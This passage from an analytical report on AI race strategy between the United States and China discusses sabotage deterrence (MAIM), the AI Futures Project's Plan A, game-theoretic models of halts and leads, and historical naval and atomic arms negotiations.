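Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a similar approach for the United States. A state would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter whatever an adversary's AI made possible. The aim is to survive the transition whatever happens, rather than to win the race or slow it. The idea comes from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It suits a trailing state at least as well,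 since that state has more reason to worry about being surprised. But it is costly, and it does nothing about a system that its builders can't control.

### Sabotaging the leader's project

A trailing state that cannot catch up and does not believe it could survive defeat can also try to stop the leader by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would do this. A state facing an adversary's bid for superintelligence is in danger whether the adversary keeps control or loses it, so it has little reason to wait. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that aggressively pursues dominance can expect its rivals to wreck the attempt.

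A state would escalate in steps, first spying on the rival project, then secretly tampering with it, then openly attacking its data centres or their power supply with cyber weapons, and only then firing missiles at them. Data centres are easier to disable than a submarine fleet because they are large, fragile and dependent on cooling and electricity. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what kinds of project would provoke an attack, and to build the largest data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill many people.

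The same threat of sabotage is supposed to lead to inspections, because a leader that knows its data centres are vulnerable has a reason to let its rival see that nothing alarming is happening inside them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that without such a threat, a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of secret work. A credible threat lowers *p* in an open race, since the leader may never finish, and it lowers *c* under a halt.

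Fear of domination makes both sabotage and a good treaty more attractive to the trailing state. Suppose, generously, that sabotage always works and returns the two states to an even race, but that it might start a war as bad as losing control (a loss of 9). A calmer trailing state (*L* = 1) does better to attack than to race on if the chance of war is below 6.7%, and a very frightened one (*L* = 3) does better to attack if that chance is below 15%. If a halt with *c* = 30% is available, the very frightened state prefers it to attacking even if there is no chance of war, while the calmer state still prefers sabotage if it thinks the chance of war is below 2.7%. A government that convinces its rival that losing means subjugation therefore gives the rival more reason to accept a sound treaty, but also more reason to attack if it cannot get one.

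#### What critics say about MAIM

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and two conclusions to examine each separately. This is useful because the threat of sabotage deters the leader only if several conditions hold at once. The trailing state must believe that the leader's success would threaten its survival, and it must notice in time that the leader is close. It also needs an attack that would work and a reason to think the leader would give way rather than retaliate. If any of these conditions fails, the leader is not deterred, or deterrence ends in war.

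Noticing in time may be the hardest of them. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but a rival might not see an acceleration in AI research that began in unreleased models. A trailing state that waited for proof could act too late, while one that acted on suspicion might attack a project that was never going to give anyone a decisive advantage.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to relying entirely on threats of attack between great powers to keep the peace. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead, arguing that the transition poses different dangers from those Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. A leader that expected sabotage would have reasons to hide or fortify its projects, and either would raise the trailing state's estimate of *c*. But if the threat exists anyway, stating it openly may be better than leaving both states to guess. Neither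 side of the debate has much experience to draw on, since no state is publicly known to have attacked another's data centres to stop it building superintelligence.

### Beliefs decide whether anyone attacks

Mueller, whose chapter is about how to prevent such attacks, argues that the decision to launch one depends less on how close AGI is or what it could do than on what leaders believe about both. A state that thought it was about to lose everything might attack out of desperation, as Japan did in 1941. It might also accept the loss of its own AI projects, which Mueller and two colleagues compare to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

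According to Mueller, a leader can discourage an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, by threatening to retaliate, or by making the existing situation more tolerable for its rival. Each approach has a weakness when the target is an AI industry. There are too many laboratories, power lines and people to protect them all, and an attacker can choose the least protected. An attack on software also takes so few resources that even a small chance of success may justify it. A threat of retaliation works only if the victim can tell who was responsible, and quiet sabotage may leave no clear evidence. Reassurance suffers from the commitment problem, since a leader's good intentions can change.

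Mueller thinks deterrence usually works, because wars between states are rare and leaders tend to avoid large risks they recognise. He also doubts that Beijing will necessarily want to attack. He advises the leading country not to oversell how much power AGI would give it, but notes that governments have limited influence over such claims because companies and investors gain from making the largest ones possible.

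RAND exercises provide some evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage changes policy advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports what participants recommended to the American government after the imagined development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage argued for a more aggressive response, so fast that it would have to bypass the government's usual procedures. This is weak evidence about what a Chinese leadership would do, because the participants were giving advice in an American exercise with no lives at stake. But the belief had the effect that Mueller's argument predicts, and haste can make a misjudged attack more likely.

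### A halt that each side could destroy

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, has designed an agreement around the threat of sabotage. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, made the 2019 argument, discussed earlier, that gradual progress could still produce a decisive strategic advantage. The group offers its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation, which it calls Plan A, and not as a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

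Plan A is therefore a long delay, with AI progress continuing under a ceiling, rather than a complete stop. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both could audit. Both would raise the permitted level of AI at the same time and rate, pausing in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts. The writer contributed to the plan but spoke only for himself.

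Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes what would stop a country from cheating (the "tinder" is the stock of chips and unused research that builds up during the delay). Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and nearly all Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of American forces. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would destroy the American data centres and stop sending the messages, and the United States could do the same to China. The plan's name for this is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

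This is a better offer to the trailing state than a promise, because the state could physically stop the leader and wouldn't have to trust the leader's intentions. It would keep *c* low for as long as that ability lasted. Forethought doubts that it would last, for reasons that become more important each year the plan continues.

Software progress would pause from about 2030, but the number of chips would keep growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks (25 times faster). In 2040 it could take less than a day. Banned algorithms would also be public, so a state that cheated could adopt them at once. A state that feared its rival might cheat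 would be tempted to do so first.

The victim would then have days or less to detect the cheating, decide how to respond and destroy the data centres. Meanwhile the cheat could copy its model weights elsewhere or send troops to defend the sites. Forethought is most worried that the victim would decide not to act. If China caught the United States breaking the deal and destroyed the American data centres, China could expect to lose its own, along with most of the factories and robots that the plan places within each side's reach. China would also fall further behind, because both countries would keep some chips in storage outside the scheme. Forethought estimates that the United States would have less than twice as much computing power as China before the destruction and ten times as much after it.

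Under Plan A, the victim of cheating has to start the destruction, knowing that its own economy will suffer in return, whereas a nuclear state retaliates after an attack. Forethought concludes that the threat is believable only if both governments remain convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would probably end in loss of control, since a state that feared only domination might prefer to race. In the trailing state's inequality, the scheme therefore depends on *dD*, the fear of catastrophe, as much as on *L*.

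Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could be programmed to destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the punishment more credible, but it would also make a false alarm far more dangerous. Mueller describes this kind of automation as the ultimate way to make a threat believable and compares it with the doomsday machine imagined by the strategist Herman Kahn. The arrangement could also tempt a government to use its power over the other's data centres in an unrelated dispute. If both sides lost their data centres, the country whose economy depended less on AI chips might end up in a stronger position.

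Forethought would rather start the other way round, by banning new computing power and letting software advance slowly, so that less builds up for a cheat to exploit. It admits that software is easier to steal and that AI systems improved this way may be harder to make safe. It also notes that Plan A would bring China almost level with the United States in chips and fully level in algorithms. This should please the trailing state and alarm the leader, since China would be much better placed to win if the deal broke down.

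### Terms that would change the answer

A treaty could persuade the trailing state to halt by lowering *c*, the chance of domination despite the halt, or *h*, the harm of being in second place. Some treaty provisions lower one but raise the other.

Inspection is the most direct way to lower *c*. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could track new chips from the start. Inspectors could use customer records to find many of the chips outside the big data centres. Astral Codex Ten cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could account for 98.5% of all existing chips. A state that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. The estimate is the planners' own, and the delay would shrink as better algorithms need fewer chips.

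Inspection can also expose a country's secrets. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would need to see inside the systems. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors who examined AI models might learn about its weapons, intelligence work and industry. A trailing state has particular reason to dislike this, because inspection would reveal its weaknesses to a stronger rival. If inspection in the example cuts *c* from 90% to 30% but raises *h* from 0.1 to 0.3, then with *L* = 1 the balance goes from −0.29 to +0.21, so the intrusion is worth accepting.

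Vaynman and Volpe would give up on controlling AI itself and have leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or technical markers. That could calm fears about particular weapons, but it would do little to lower *c* because a civilian company could still build superintelligence.

Limits on computing power matter because a leader can keep its promise for years and then restart from a much stronger position. Forethought puts the United States' share of computing power before the deal at 80% and China's at 8%, a ratio of ten to one that a freeze on new chips would preserve. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simpler agreement between the two countries to cap the power capacity of new data centres, on the argument that self-improving AI needs enormous additions of capacity.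 If each side could add as much computing power as China has now, the ratio would fall to 5.5 to one. That is better for the trailing state, but only a limit on the leader's existing stock would much change what happens the day after the deal collapses. The chips that Plan A leaves in storage are therefore a weak point.

A cap on chips alone would not stop algorithms from improving. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, describes a draft treaty that would monitor or forbid training runs above certain thresholds and also restrict some kinds of research. Without the research restrictions, *c* would keep rising for the trailing state.

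Shared benefits mainly lower *h*. In the example with *c* = 30% and *L* = 1, the trailing state rejects the halt if second place lowers its payoff by more than 0.6, which is more than half the value of winning the race outright. Plan A would make the same AI systems available everywhere and share some of the wealth they produce. It would also limit AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor. Without this, a country growing by 150% a year would become about nine times larger relative to one growing by 100% after ten years. Unequal growth under a halt could therefore become a new route to domination and raise *c* as well as *h*.

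Mueller advises making rewards continuous and conditional, so that each side always has something to lose by breaking the agreement. A single large payment at the start would not give the leading state this reason to comply. Friedman suggests that AI could further concentrate power in the Chinese party-state at home, whatever happened abroad, so the leadership might value it for reasons unrelated to the race. A halt that withheld such AI would have a higher *h* for the leadership than for the country.

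The leader has to agree to a halt too. In the example, a leader that also values victory and fears defeat at 1 gets 0.41 from an open race. A halt under which it still had a chance *c* of dominance would be worth 0.8 × *c* to it, so it would accept only if *c* were above 51%. The trailing state accepts below 63% if its *L* is 1 and below 74% if its *L* is 3. Its fear therefore widens the range of possible deals, but every deal in that range leaves the leader with better than even odds of dominance. If inspections brought *c* down to 30%, the trailing state would accept the halt but the leader would not. If both governments put the risk of losing control at 10% instead of 2%, the leader would prefer even a watertight halt to an open race, and both would accept a halt with those inspections.

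## Why do published models disagree about the effect of a wider lead?

In the leader's inequality, better odds of winning make a halt less attractive, because a state that expects to win gives up more by stopping. But in several published models, a state becomes more willing to stop or take care as its lead grows. The algebra is correct in both cases, and the models differ mostly in what they assume a halt does to the leader's chance of winning afterwards.

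### A pause that keeps the lead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) aims to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In its model, which has not been peer-reviewed, two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and the game ends when one of them builds superintelligence.

If a state wins and keeps control of its system, it gets a payoff of 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. At *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing, which is the closest the model comes to a decisive strategic advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*, where *C* is the harm from catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. *C* can exceed 1, so a government may fear catastrophe more than defeat.

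The safety level, *s*, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. But a state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on the scale that measures the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size.

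Luck can override the gap, and the uncertainty, σ, sets how often it does. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ)).

With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader wins 73% of the time. Its chance rises to 92% if it races while the trailing state pauses, and falls to 38% if it pauses while the trailing state races.

A pair of choices is stable if neither state would gain by changing its own choice alone. Four cases are possible, depending on which pairs are stable. In Safe Harmony, the only stable pair is for both states to pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable pair is for both to race. In Trust, as in a stag hunt, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses although it knows that the trailing state will race to overtake it.

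To find out which outcome applies, Roussel and colleagues calculate how large *C* must be before a state will pause. If its rival pauses, a state also pauses when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)] × *q* − 1,

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. With *W* = 1, *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the two brackets multiply to 5.18. At parity *q* is 0.5, so each state pauses when *C* is at least 5.18 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59. At a gap of 0.1, the leader's rival wins only 27% of the time, so the leader needs only 0.39. The trailing state's rival wins 73% of the time, so the trailing state needs 2.79. A similar formula gives the higher value of *C* at which a state would pause even against a rival that races.

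| Gap | Leader pauses if its rival does | Trailing state pauses if its rival does | Leader pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| 0.2 | always | 3.56 | 1.35 |

A wide lead makes a mutual pause harder to get when fear of catastrophe is moderate, but easier to rely on when that fear is great. Suppose both governments think catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 2). At parity the game is Trust, and a mutual pause can hold if each is sure the other will pause. At a gap of 0.1 the trailing state races whatever happens, so the leader races too, which is Preemption. At 0.2 the leader is far enough ahead to pause even though the trailing state still races. This is Subversion, which at this value of *C* appears only at gaps above about 0.17. If *C* is 4 instead, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 turns Trust into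 Safe Harmony.

A smaller prize makes both states more willing to pause. At a gap of 0.1, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 makes the leader willing to join a pause at any *C* and lowers the trailing state's threshold from 2.79 to 1.65. States are also more willing to pause when the race depends more on luck. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold at parity from 1.59 to 0.76, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds of winning by less. In the equations, σ measures doubt about who will win, since one of the states always builds superintelligence, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

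### Why the leader never prefers an open race

In this model, a mutual pause changes neither the gap between the two states nor their odds of winning. A leader with a 73% chance of winning a race has the same chance after a mutual pause, and the resulting superintelligence is certain to be safe. With *W* = 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.73 to the leader, while a mutual race is worth 0.62 − 0.15*C*. The leader prefers the pause whatever *C* is, so deadlock cannot occur.

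The leader's only reason to refuse a halt is that it could gain by racing while the other side pauses, and that gain shrinks as its lead grows. At a gap of 0.1, racing alone raises the leader's chance of winning from 73% to 92%. At 0.2, it raises the chance from 88% to 97%, which is hardly worth a 15% risk of catastrophe. The trailing state has much more to gain from cheating at a gap of 0.1, where racing alone raises its chance from 27% to 62%.

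For the same reason, fear of domination makes the trailing state less willing to halt. A mutual pause does not protect that state, because the leader is still likely to win once the pause ends. In the trailing state's inequality, its chance of being dominated is therefore the same under a halt (*c*) as in a race (*p*). Fear of domination gives it no reason to prefer the halt, but does increase the reward for cheating. At a gap of 0.1, each extra 0.1 of *W* raises the trailing state's threshold by 0.38 and the leader's by only 0.14.

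The assumption fits a pause that both sides expect to end, but it fits a prohibition much less well. Yet Roussel and colleagues begin with the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called in 2025 for a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. In their model, "pausing" is closer to developing slowly and carefully than to giving up on superintelligence, because a state that pauses can still build it first. At parity, it does so 18% of the time even against a rival that races.

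Their own thresholds also seem to weaken their case that a moratorium is becoming more likely. They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing polls of Americans, the safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up, and the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed. Most of this evidence concerns the leader and its allies, but in the model the leader needs the least persuading. At a gap of 0.1, a pause fails unless the trailing state puts *C* above 2.79.

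### An older result about careful leaders

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) linked a wide lead to restraint before the debate about moratoriums began. The report became a journal article in 2016, and most later models start from it. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

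Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, *e*. A safe victory for a rival is worth 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the second team can overtake the first only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by at least the gap. The leader can be careful up to the point where that gamble starts to pay, which comes at

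safety level = gap / *e*.

When enmity (*e*) is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk. A leader that is at least 1 ahead takes every precaution. When enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 cuts the risk to 40%.

Nobody in this model can choose to stop. A leader that takes every precaution still builds the AI and keeps the whole prize, so precautions only slow it down. The finding is therefore good evidence that a comfortable lead makes a state more careful during a race, but no evidence that the state would agree to end the race.

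Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. By their formulas, two bitter rivals with capabilities between 0 and 3 never cause a disaster if neither knows any capability, including its own. The probability of disaster is 15% if each knows only its own capability and 30% if each knows both, because a leader that discovers it is barely ahead cuts corners to stay there. Treaty inspections could have the same effect if they showed two states to be closer than either had thought.

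In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead uses a contest in which a better performance only improves the odds of winning. It calls a race more decisive when a small lead improves those odds by more. In the paper's results, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because being slightly less cautious then greatly improves a team's chance of winning.

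In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but drastically reduce their safety in order to win if they are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk unless the race is highly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's progress with the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued without knowing how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

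The trailing state behaves less predictably. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide whether to use a new technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A government that regards defeat as almost as bad as disaster has little to lose by gambling, and it has more reason to gamble when it is far behind. Someone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage believes in very high enmity, so the finding that a larger gap lowers the risk does not apply in that case.

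### When the halt takes the prize away

The effect of the lead reverses in Roussel and colleagues' model if a mutual pause is permanent and leaves neither state dominant, so that each gets 0.5, halfway between the payoffs for winning and losing at *W* = 1. Everything else stays the same, including what happens when one side cheats. The table compares the values of *C* above which each state keeps to a pause if its rival does.

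| Gap | Leader, if the pause keeps the odds | Trailing state, if the pause keeps the odds | Leader, if the pause ends the contest | Trailing state, if the pause ends the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 2.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | always | 3.56 | 2.23 | always |

At parity the change makes no difference, since half the prize is worth the same as an even chance of all of it. With the change, a wider gap makes the leader harder to persuade to halt and the trailing state easier. At a gap of 0.1, a halt would lower the leader's expected share of the prize from 0.73 to 0.5 and raise the trailing state's from 0.27 to 0.5.

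Deadlock also becomes possible. The leader prefers an open race to a mutual halt if *C* is below 0.81 at a gap of 0.1, or below 1.66 at a gap of 0.2. This agrees with the leader's inequality, which also gives the leader the same payoff from a halt regardless of its lead.

A lead can make a state more willing to halt even if the halt is temporary and weakens its position. At a gap of 0.1, the leader is exactly as willing to comply as a state at parity if the halt is worth about 0.57 to it. It is more willing if the halt is worth more than that, and less willing if it is worth less. A treaty that let the leader keep a modest part of its edge, for example through larger permitted stocks of chips, might therefore persuade it to join. This concession would lower the trailing state's payoff, because any gain for the leader above 0.5 is a loss for the trailing state, but the trailing state would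 still be better off than under a pause that left the odds unchanged.

### A leader that waits to be caught

Both versions of that model end with a winner, but the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) has no finish line. They start from Amodei's September 2026 proposal to pace the frontier and ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. They suggest their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

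Each company can set its speed anywhere from 0 to 1 at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk generally grows the further ahead that company is. A company's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The leader therefore earns more than its rival for as long as it stays ahead, but no lead is large enough to end the contest.

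What the companies do depends on the size of the risk, which Fudenberg and Koh condense into an effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety line as valuable as it really is. Three cases follow:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain permanent pacing from a tie at the safety line. Here, pacing means advancing together at the speed of safety research.
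- If it lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable, so the result depends on what each company expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, universal racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that always raced.

With the example values α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, to 0.1 and 0.2 at *g* = 0.9, because pacing then means giving up very little growth.

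In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind races at full speed until it catches up. If the risk is high enough and the leader would not lose too much by giving up its lead, the leader waits, either stopping or advancing only as fast as safety research does. Once the two are level, they pace together. The follower has a reason to hurry because waiting becomes less attractive to the leader the longer the follower takes to catch up.

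In their example, the leader is level with safety research, the follower is 0.1 behind, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of its present profit, the leader gets 0.345 by racing at once. Waiting gets it about 0.37 if the follower slows down once it catches up, but 0.340 if the follower keeps racing, so in that case the leader races.

A wider lead weakens the case for waiting in this model, because the leader loses profit while its rival catches up, and a larger gap takes longer to close. With the same numbers, a leader whose lead exceeds about 0.29 races on instead of waiting, although it faces the same danger. The willingness to give up a lead therefore falls as the lead grows, the opposite of the result in Roussel and colleagues. The cause is again the terms of the halt. A pause freezes the gap in their model, whereas in this one the leader can have joint restraint only by letting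 the gap close.

The companies can respond to each other in time only if they can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when every new model stays inside the company for a fixed period before release, so that a company that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. Pacing can still hold with any length of delay if the effective hazard is above the upper boundary, but only with a short delay if the hazard lies between the two boundaries. With the same profits, pacing holds for delays of up to about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, and up to 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The unit is arbitrary, but if it were a year, the limits would be about seven months and one month. For two governments, this is an argument for inspecting unreleased models as well as released ones.

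The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted the harm to everyone else, as a government might. But a government that believes in a decisive strategic advantage thinks there is a final prize, and the model has none. Its results are therefore more relevant to states that expect AI to bring wealth and influence than to those that expect permanent dominance.

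### Models in which neither side leads

The RAND study by Abraham and colleagues cannot show what a wider lead does, since its two countries are identical. Its simplest version, in which each country chooses its pace only once, is still useful for seeing what a larger prize does. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which in this model is the harm from hurried development and not the chance of dominance under a halt. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates is first with chance *x*, which is less than half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

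(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3, that gain is 1.2, so a harm above 1.2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Doubling the difference between first and second place doubles the harm needed. A bigger winner's advantage therefore makes restraint harder for both countries, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

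Since restraint here means only a slower and safer race, a lead would probably have the same effect as in the other models of that kind. A country with a 90% chance of being first at the normal pace could raise that chance by at most ten percentage points by accelerating, so it would have less reason to hurry than a country level with its rival. Unlike in Roussel and colleagues' model, though, it would gain nothing by restraining itself alone, because both countries face the full danger if either accelerates.

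In the basic game in Root's RAND paper, the United States and China sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Root finds that the incentive to compete is stronger when he adds "wonder weapons", his term for destabilising arms that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Allowing preemptive strikes and repeating the game also strengthen that incentive.

Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can help countries cooperate. In their model, each country can threaten to accelerate forever if the other accelerates once. The threat works when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. Root finds that countries can cooperate by limiting the spread of AGI only once he adds the shared risks, which accumulate over time.

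The table compares the models. It includes the altered version of the model by Roussel and colleagues because that version comes closest to representing a halt that would stop anyone from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

| Model | What a halt means | Wider lead: effect on the leader | Wider lead: effect on the trailing state | Larger winner's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | Both pause, and the odds of winning stay the same | More willing to pause | Less willing to pause | Both less willing |
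| The same model, altered | Both stop for good, and each gets half the prize | Less willing | More willing | Leader less willing; trailing state more willing only if cheating would give it less than an even chance |
| Armstrong and colleagues | No halt; teams choose how careful to be | More careful | Gains less by cutting corners | Leader less careful (through higher enmity) |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | No halt; states choose how careful to be | Competes less if the gap is public | Competes less if the gap is public | Less careful (through higher enmity) |
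| Stafford and colleagues | No halt; states choose whether to use a technology before it is safe | Overall risk falls if enmity is low and rises if it is high | Holds back while behind, unless it is both hostile and capable | A wide gap becomes dangerous (through higher enmity) |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The leader waits until its rival catches up, then both keep pace with safety research | Less willing to wait | Races while it is behind | No final prize |
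| Abraham and colleagues | A normal pace instead of an accelerated one; AGI still arrives | Countries are equal | Countries are equal | Both less willing |
| Root | Cooperation instead of sabotage | Not separated | Not separated | Stronger incentive to compete (through wonder weapons) |

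## How did leading and trailing powers behave in earlier arms negotiations?

The models' predictions reverse depending on whether a halt preserves or removes the leader's advantage. Governments have proposed both kinds of limit before, on battleships, atomic bombs, multiple-warhead missiles and missile defences. The leading state usually offered limits that would have kept it ahead and resisted those that would not. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, however, the United States, which was able to build the most battleships, proposed that everyone stop building them, and the others agreed.

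### Churchill's naval holiday, 1912–13

In 1912 Britain had the largest navy in the world, and Germany was its closest rival. Both were building dreadnoughts, fast and heavily armed battleships that had made older ones obsolete after their introduction in 1906. British governments thought the country needed command of the sea to survive, since it imported most of its food and a blockade could starve it. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, wanted a fleet strong enough that even Britain would risk too much by attacking it.

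On 18 March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told the House of Commons that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany. He then suggested that both countries stop building for a year. He expected Germany to start three large ships in 1913 and Britain to start five in response. If Germany started none, Britain would start none either, and Germany would save six to seven million pounds.

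The holiday would have made almost no difference to the ratio between the fleets. Suppose Germany had 20 dreadnoughts and Britain had 32, or 60% more. After a normal year of building they would have 23 and 37, and Britain would still have about 60% more. Under the holiday, Germany would have saved money but stayed proportionally as far behind as before.

Kaiser Wilhelm II replied privately that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In talks with the British minister Richard Haldane the month before, Germany had asked Britain to promise neutrality in a European war in exchange for naval restraint, and Britain had refused. Days after Churchill's speech, Germany published a law that added three battleships to its programme. Churchill repeated his offer in March 1913, and in October he specified that Britain would delay four ships for twelve months if Germany delayed two. Tirpitz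 objected that idle shipyards would have to dismiss their workers and that Germany would have to make up the missing ships later.

Germany refused Churchill's offer because it wanted a political concession in return for restraint and he offered only a financial saving, not because it expected to overtake Britain. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept 16 British battleships for every 10 German ones, which was Churchill's own ratio. The offer also suited Churchill at home, where many of his fellow Liberals wanted to spend less on the navy. Both countries kept building until they went to war in August 1914.

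### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States held the only atomic bombs in 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan for controlling them to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for an international authority that would control uranium supplies and own or manage every dangerous plant. Only the authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise misuse. Inspection would also be easier, because any dangerous plant that the authority did not run would be a violation.

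Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its knowledge only after the control system was working and the members had agreed on punishments. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Baruch explained that a country would need "more than words" before it gave up "any winning weapons". He thought another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but a state that seized one of the international authority's plants might need only twelve months.

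Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His convention would first ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons, and governments would consider ways to check compliance only afterwards, according to an American official history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. The draft required signatories to destroy all their stocks within three months of signing, as Australia's delegation reported home in *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*.

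Each side's proposed order of steps would have left the other side exposed. If Baruch's system had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs, while foreign inspectors would have learned where the Soviet Union kept its uranium and plants. Under Gromyko's convention, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no means of checking whether the Soviet Union was building any, though American scientists would still have known how to make more. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled that Gromyko's proposal was "thoroughly disingenuous" and obscured the basic issue of inspection (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946).

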